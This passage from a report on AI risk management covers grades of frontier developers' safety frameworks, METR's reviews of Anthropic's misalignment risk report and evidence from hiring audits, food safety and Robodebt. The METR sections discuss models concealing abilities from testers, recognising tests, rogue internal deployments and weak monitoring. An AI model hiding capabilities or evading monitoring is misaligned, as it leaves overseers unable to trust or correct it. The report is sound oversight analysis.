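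The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation concerned with extreme risks, asked a panel of experts to grade each company's overall conduct, including present harms and how much it discloses. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is more capable than people.

The second project scored only the written frameworks, against practices from other safety-critical industries. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would score 52%. The leading developers could therefore improve a good deal by borrowing from each other, but roughly half of what the graders wanted did not appear in any framework.

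The scores depend on what the graders chose to count. Both projects relied heavily on what companies disclose, so they would underrate a careful developer that published little and might overrate a careless one that wrote well. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since then. The grades are better evidence of gaps in the documents than of how dangerous any company's models are.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than grading documents. It focused on the risk of a *rogue deployment*, in which agents run without their developers' knowledge or permission. Looking at four companies in the same month makes it easier to see which weaknesses they share.

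### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed public arguments a developer has made about its own models. Its 186 pages cover misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

On misalignment, Anthropic's argument resembles a safety case. It runs through a series of claims, of which these carry most of the weight:

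- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can conceal from testers.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- Misalignment that appears only in some situations is a low risk, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.
- If undetected misalignment did affect a model's behaviour everywhere, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

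Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was low, up from very low in its previous report. It also listed ways this conclusion might be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, in which case good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as it stood in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

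How long the low rating remains valid depends on the reason for it. Good training and close monitoring may also keep a more capable successor safe, but the argument that a model could not do much damage weakens with every new release until it no longer holds. According to METR, Anthropic did not yet have a strong enough argument to replace the one based on limited capability.

Jurkovic and colleagues had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the 186-page public version. These led them to think that the company's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

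Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic later gave METR. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in its review of the February 2026 risk report, agreeing that the risk from automated research was very low but finding the evidence inadequate. One problem was a staff survey with too few people and answer options, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its conclusion about the risk on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

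In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such a threshold is meant to give people time to prepare, and they lose some of that time if they find out months later that a model may have crossed it.

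### Can an evaluator inside the company be independent?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have much closer access than before, similar to that of employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings, but it can still require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them.

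That last power has already affected what METR could publish. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, since publishing a faster way to train models could increase the risk being assessed. But without that evidence, readers have to take METR's word for the result.

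In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says she thinks companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. She also thinks the science is too young for outsiders to rely on an evaluator's judgement alone. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell a good evaluator from one that is friendly to the company.

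Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has few staff, and it discloses that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners.

METR's reviews are some evidence against the harshest version of this criticism, because an evaluator that only wanted to please would be unlikely to have written "far from adequate". But they cannot show what would happen if METR found something that threatened a major release. It would be a better test if the law gave evaluators access and a regulator or an independent fund paid for their work. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

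### Do the frameworks start from too short a list?

Safety engineers can object that these frameworks skip the open-ended search for hazards that STPA and FMEA provide. A developer that starts with three or four catastrophes has already decided what to look for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that hardly any company had a systematic way to identify risks not already on its list.

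A harm can fall outside the list of risks a developer tracks. OpenAI's thresholds cover weapons, cyberattacks and models that improve themselves, so none of them could have stopped the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Specialists disagree about whether manipulation belongs on the list. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025 and now deals with it through other policies, whereas the EU Code makes harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

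Developers can reply that they keep the list of risks short deliberately, because their specialists have limited time, an epidemic is harder to reverse than a bad chatbot update, and other teams deal with everyday harms. These are good reasons to put the worst outcomes first, but weaker reasons for having no procedure to find new risks, because a developer can still apply STPA to its own training, testing and release process. Staff doing so might have asked who would notice if a classifier stopped covering some requests, and how soon.

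### Who can change the limits?

Developers can change the limits they set for themselves. Early versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to hold back a model until the required safeguards were in place. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised version 3, released in February 2026, for dropping the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange that followed. Calvin also objected that Anthropic's separate framework for complying with the new laws places no binding limits on the models it uses internally.

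OpenAI has made similar changes. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework cut the number of capability levels from four to two. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticises this cut because the lower levels had helped outsiders follow how a model's danger was growing. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the decision, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

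Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes to the company's policy as necessary for flexibility. He also argues that a safety-minded company has more influence over other developers if it stays at the front, and that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on. He listed decisions that cost Anthropic money, such as strict filters on biological questions and the delayed release of a powerful model. AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy With Risk Reports, External Review* describes additions in version 3 of the policy, including regular risk reports and outside reviews. These additions gave METR much of the material it criticised.

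The argument that a developer may relax its limits when a rival does has some force, and companies do sometimes slow down without a rule that makes them. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training in 2026 after a series of misalignment incidents. But if every developer uses this argument, the least careful company ends up influencing the limits of all the others.

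Developers will have to revise some thresholds, because a threshold is meaningless once the test behind it is no longer informative. Outsiders should watch the timing, since a developer that revises a threshold as its models approach it invites the same suspicion as a vendor that sets its limit after the test, even if the new threshold is better. SB 53 requires large developers to publish significant changes and explain them, but it still allows them to loosen a limit. A limit would be binding only if an outside body could refuse changes to it.

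## Does organisational risk management reduce harm?

A company can adopt a risk management process, follow it exactly, and still harm as many people as it would have without one. A survey can show whether organisations have adopted a process, but checking whether staff follow it requires comparing the documents with the work, as an auditor does. Finding out whether the process prevents harm requires comparing organisations that use it with similar ones that don't, ideally with data from before and after it was adopted.

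There are plenty of surveys of how organisations manage AI risks, a few good audits and almost no studies that measure harm. In the hiring example, a survey would record that the council has a fundamental rights impact assessment, and an auditor would check whether its recruiters really reread the rejected applications of people with career gaps. To find out whether applicants are better off, someone would have to count wrongful rejections with and without the rereading.

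### How many organisations have a process?

Gallagher, an insurance broker, surveyed more than 1,200 businesses worldwide. Risk & Insurance's *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind* (2026) reports that 43% had no formal framework for managing AI risk. *AI Adoption Accelerates as Governance and Risk Lag* (2026) reports that 63% in the same survey used AI in at least part of the business, up from 45% a year earlier.

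AuditBoard, which sells risk and compliance software, asked a stricter question: whether businesses had fully implemented an AI governance programme. Only 25% of respondents worked for one that had, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Only a quarter of businesses have a fully implemented AI governance program*. The 412 respondents came from an online panel, as HRD's *Few employers have fully implemented AI governance* reports, and all worked in risk, compliance or audit. Companies too small to employ such people are barely represented, so the true share is probably lower.

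The figures are lower still for measures that staff have to practise or enforce. In a poll by ISACA, an association of IT audit and security professionals, 38% of respondents said their organisation required staff to disclose when AI had helped to produce their work, but fewer than half of those said it enforced the rule consistently (*AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape*, 2026). Only 12% had a documented and regularly tested way to shut down an AI system, and 56% did not know how long a shutdown would take. The software company Arctera surveyed 500 decision-makers in finance, healthcare and energy. Compare the Cloud's *Survey* reports that 55% had introduced AI policies, training and review steps, but only 19% had the controls to prove how staff had handled AI-assisted work.

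Each sponsor sells insurance, software or training to organisations that worry about these gaps, so it has a reason to publicise them. But respondents may be reluctant to admit that their employer has no process. The surveys are good enough to show that many companies use AI without a working risk process, but not precisely how many.

### Do employers carry it out? New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied attempt to make employers check AI hiring tools. Since July 2023, an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

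The auditor compares the tool's results for people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women go through to the next stage, the women's *impact ratio* is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

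For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers for these documents about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not conclude that most of the employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two employers could use the same software and reach opposite answers, depending on how much weight they say they give the score. An employer with no published audit might be breaking the law, might have decided that the law did not apply, or might not use AI at all.

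The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, later examined how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. Enforcement depended on complaints, yet 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

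A published audit may not reveal much either. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 audits and found missing data, unexplained groupings and measures that did not match how employers used the tools. Missing data can change an audit's conclusion. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is a comfortable 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selects only 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.73.

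These audits also cover only sex, race and ethnicity. The vendor in the hiring example could pass with excellent ratios even if its system rejected people who had been off work because of illness.

### Do US federal agencies carry it out?

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the White House budget office's minimum practices to their high-impact AI, or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the required entries for 90 systems in use. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed the independent review was unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update and did not reply.

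Some agencies reduced the work by reclassifying systems. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. This may well be correct, because an office assistant rarely decides anything about a person's rights. But an agency that classifies its own systems has the same freedom as a New York employer to decide whether the rules apply, so outsiders need to see its reasons.

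The Department of Homeland Security often did not explain why it had lowered a system's risk rating. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes a border identity system that the department downgraded without explanation in its July update, deleting the safeguards it had previously listed. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, said that "the file gets thinner" once the department decides a risk is lower. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) judged in October that the department still had not met even the administration's minimal standards.

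Classification matters just as much in recruitment. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The office reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic supplies a separate justification for the decision. The council's recruiters never open most of the applications that the system marks as unqualified, so they cannot supply one for those applications. A federal agency that worked in the same way could not honestly use this reasoning, but the agency itself would decide whether its system was high-impact.

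Inspectors who look inside an agency can find things that its inventory does not show. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general examined five AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority, and found no testing documents for four of them. Staff said they had checked the data but had not made documentation a priority. If so, a survey of documents would have underrated their work, but without records the inspectors could not tell whether the checks were good. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact AI by April. In September its inspector general called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

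Staff shortages explain part of this. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support its AI tools. An Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). A control that depends on people reading things stops working when those people leave, even if its documentation stays the same.

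The problem also predates the current rules. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI policies.

### Evidence from pollution and food safety

Nobody seems to have published a study that compares harm at organisations with and without AI risk management. The nearest evidence comes from older laws that work in a similar way. In 2003 the political scientists Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called these laws *management-based regulation*. They require a firm to study its own risks, plan how to reduce them and keep records, whereas other laws tell the firm which equipment to install or limit the harm it causes. Coglianese and Lazer argued that management-based regulation suits industries where firms differ too much for one technical rule and where the regulator cannot easily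 measure the harm. They also warned that firms will not always plan in the public's interest, so the government still has to check.

In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) tested whether requiring factories to plan for pollution reduces their toxic releases. In the 1990s, 14 US states began to require factories to review their processes and write plans for reducing pollution, but mostly let the factories decide whether to carry out the plans. Bennear compared about 31,000 factories across the country before and after these laws took effect. Factories under the laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others, although the effect faded after about six years.

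That is a large effect for a law that requires little more than a plan, but there are several reasons for caution. The factories reported their own releases and counted them in pounds, so a factory could improve its total by cutting a heavy but fairly harmless chemical. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution, but points out that reported releases depend partly on whether regulators can verify them. States that passed these laws may have differed from the rest in other ways. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) raised a related doubt about a voluntary programme, which is that firms might have made the cuts credited to it anyway.

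Food producers use a method closer to the one in the AI Act. In *hazard analysis and critical control points* (HACCP), a producer lists what could make its food unsafe, chooses the steps where it can control each hazard, sets limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and records whether it meets them. A 1996 rule made HACCP compulsory for meat and poultry plants in the United States. Government tests found salmonella on 20% of chickens before the rule and on about 10% in the first years afterwards.

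The same rule also set maximum salmonella rates and had government staff test plants against them, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from the plants' own analysis. By 2005 the rate had risen back to about 16%, although every plant still had its HACCP plan. In 2008 the government began to publish the names of plants with poor results, and by 2010 the rate was about 7%. Other things changed in those years too, but the sequence suggests that plans worked better when someone outside the plant measured the results.

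Travis Minor and Matt Parrett estimated in 2017 that mandatory hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) for fruit juice had prevented about 460 to 510 illnesses a year in the United States. Their estimate relies on recorded outbreaks, but most stomach upsets are never recorded.

AI resembles these industries in the ways that Coglianese and Lazer thought important. A hiring system, a medical scanner and a chatbot have little in common technically, and the companies that build them know far more about them than any regulator. But AI's harms can be harder to detect and prevent. A factory can weigh its chemicals and an inspector can swab a chicken, whereas the council learns about a wrongful rejection only if someone rereads the application. Thorough cooking kills salmonella, but no step in building a system that ranks applicants removes discrimination as dependably, and two competent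 analysts may not even list the same hazards.

The companies' incentives also differ. A factory saves money by wasting less solvent, and a food company has a strong reason to prevent an outbreak that could be traced to it. A vendor whose system wrongly rejects 170 applicants a year may never lose a customer over it. The 30% figure from pollution planning is therefore a reason to think that compulsory planning can work, but it is a poor forecast of what such planning will achieve for AI.

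### What happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, Robodebt, to reclaim money from people who had received welfare benefits. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, the system would assign them an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing, and treat them as having cheated. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier.

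The government unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people, according to Australia's Federal Court. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it "neither fair nor legal". The commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

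The Commission found that in 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The proposal that reached the cabinet nevertheless indicated that no change in the law was needed. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled against debts based on averaging, but the government neither appealed nor stopped using the method. In 2018 an outside law firm again advised, in a draft, that the method was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The government stopped averaging only in November 2019, after a court challenge and advice from the Solicitor-General.

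One department was responsible for the law and another ran the scheme, so the people who had the first legal warning did not build the system. But unclear duties explain only part of the failure, because senior officials in both departments learned of the legal doubts. A register entry reading "averaging may be unlawful" would have changed little unless somebody with the power to stop the scheme had to respond to it. The Commission recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

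Robodebt was an automated system that applied a fixed formula and did not learn from data, and anyone could have found its fault by hand in an afternoon. The case therefore cannot show whether hazard analysis would uncover an obscure penalty inside a language model. It also cannot show how often AI projects go wrong, because inquiries study only the disasters. It does show that an organisation can know about a serious hazard for years and carry on. Replacing the formula with AI would not have changed that, and might have made the error harder for tribunals and claimants to explain.

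### Is it only for show?

Critics call this *symbolic compliance*, in which an organisation sets up offices and procedures that make it look as if it obeys the law but carries on working as before. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued from the early 1990s that many US employers had responded to civil rights law in this way. Judges came to treat an anti-discrimination policy as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether it worked. Gerchick and colleagues mention a similar worry about "audit washing", where a weak audit makes a biased tool look safe.

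Much of the evidence on AI fits this criticism. Few New York employers published anything, and none of the organisations that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed had assessed rights in a structured way. Regulators have found risk records that were late or inaccurate, and the highest score in one grading of leading AI developers' safety frameworks was 35%. This evidence doesn't prove that companies act in bad faith, because a new process with too few staff would produce much the same results.

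Research on diversity programmes gives a good, though indirect, reason to care more about who is responsible for a risk than about how many staff have taken a course. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) studied 708 private US workplaces over three decades to see which programmes led to more women and Black people in management. Training managers and rating them on diversity did little. The broadest gains followed when an employer made a particular person or committee responsible for the results. However, the study measured representation in management rather than harm from AI, and employers who assigned this responsibility may have been more committed to diversity to begin with.

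### What does it cost small firms?

A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend between 193,000 and 330,000 euros to set one up under the AI Act, and about 71,400 euros a year to maintain it. A vendor with ten customers would have to recover 7,140 euros a year from each, while a rival with 500 customers would need about 143. Large vendors could be happy with this cost because it would drive out smaller competitors, including some with better products.

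Those estimates are for a company that starts from nothing, and the 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized companies use a simpler system. It is reasonable to reduce their paperwork but harder to defend reducing their analysis, because a vendor with 12 employees can rank as many applicants as one with 12,000, and an applicant with a career gap loses the same chance at a job whatever the vendor's size. Regulators could save small firms more money by supplying shared test data and worked examples than by excusing them from testing.

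### What outside inspection adds

The clearest evidence for inspection comes from California, where the safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that could have been chosen but were not. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%, with no sign of lost jobs. Because selection was random, the difference cannot be explained by safer firms choosing to be inspected. However, the inspectors were looking for physical dangers such as unguarded saws, which are easier to spot than unfair rankings by an AI system.

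The reliability of an audit also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a trial in which some factories were instead assigned an auditor at random, a central fund paid the fee, and other engineers rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Employers in New York choose and pay their own bias auditors, and the AI Act does not require the vendor of a recruitment system to use an outside assessor.

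Inspectors also need enough skill to recognise a problem. New York's inspectors missed most of them, finding one where the Comptroller found 17. An inspector of the council's system could take over the random check of rejected applications, have experienced recruiters review them without seeing the scores, and compare the number of mistakes with the vendor's risk register. The work would take a few days, and the vendor would not know in advance which applications the inspector would pick.
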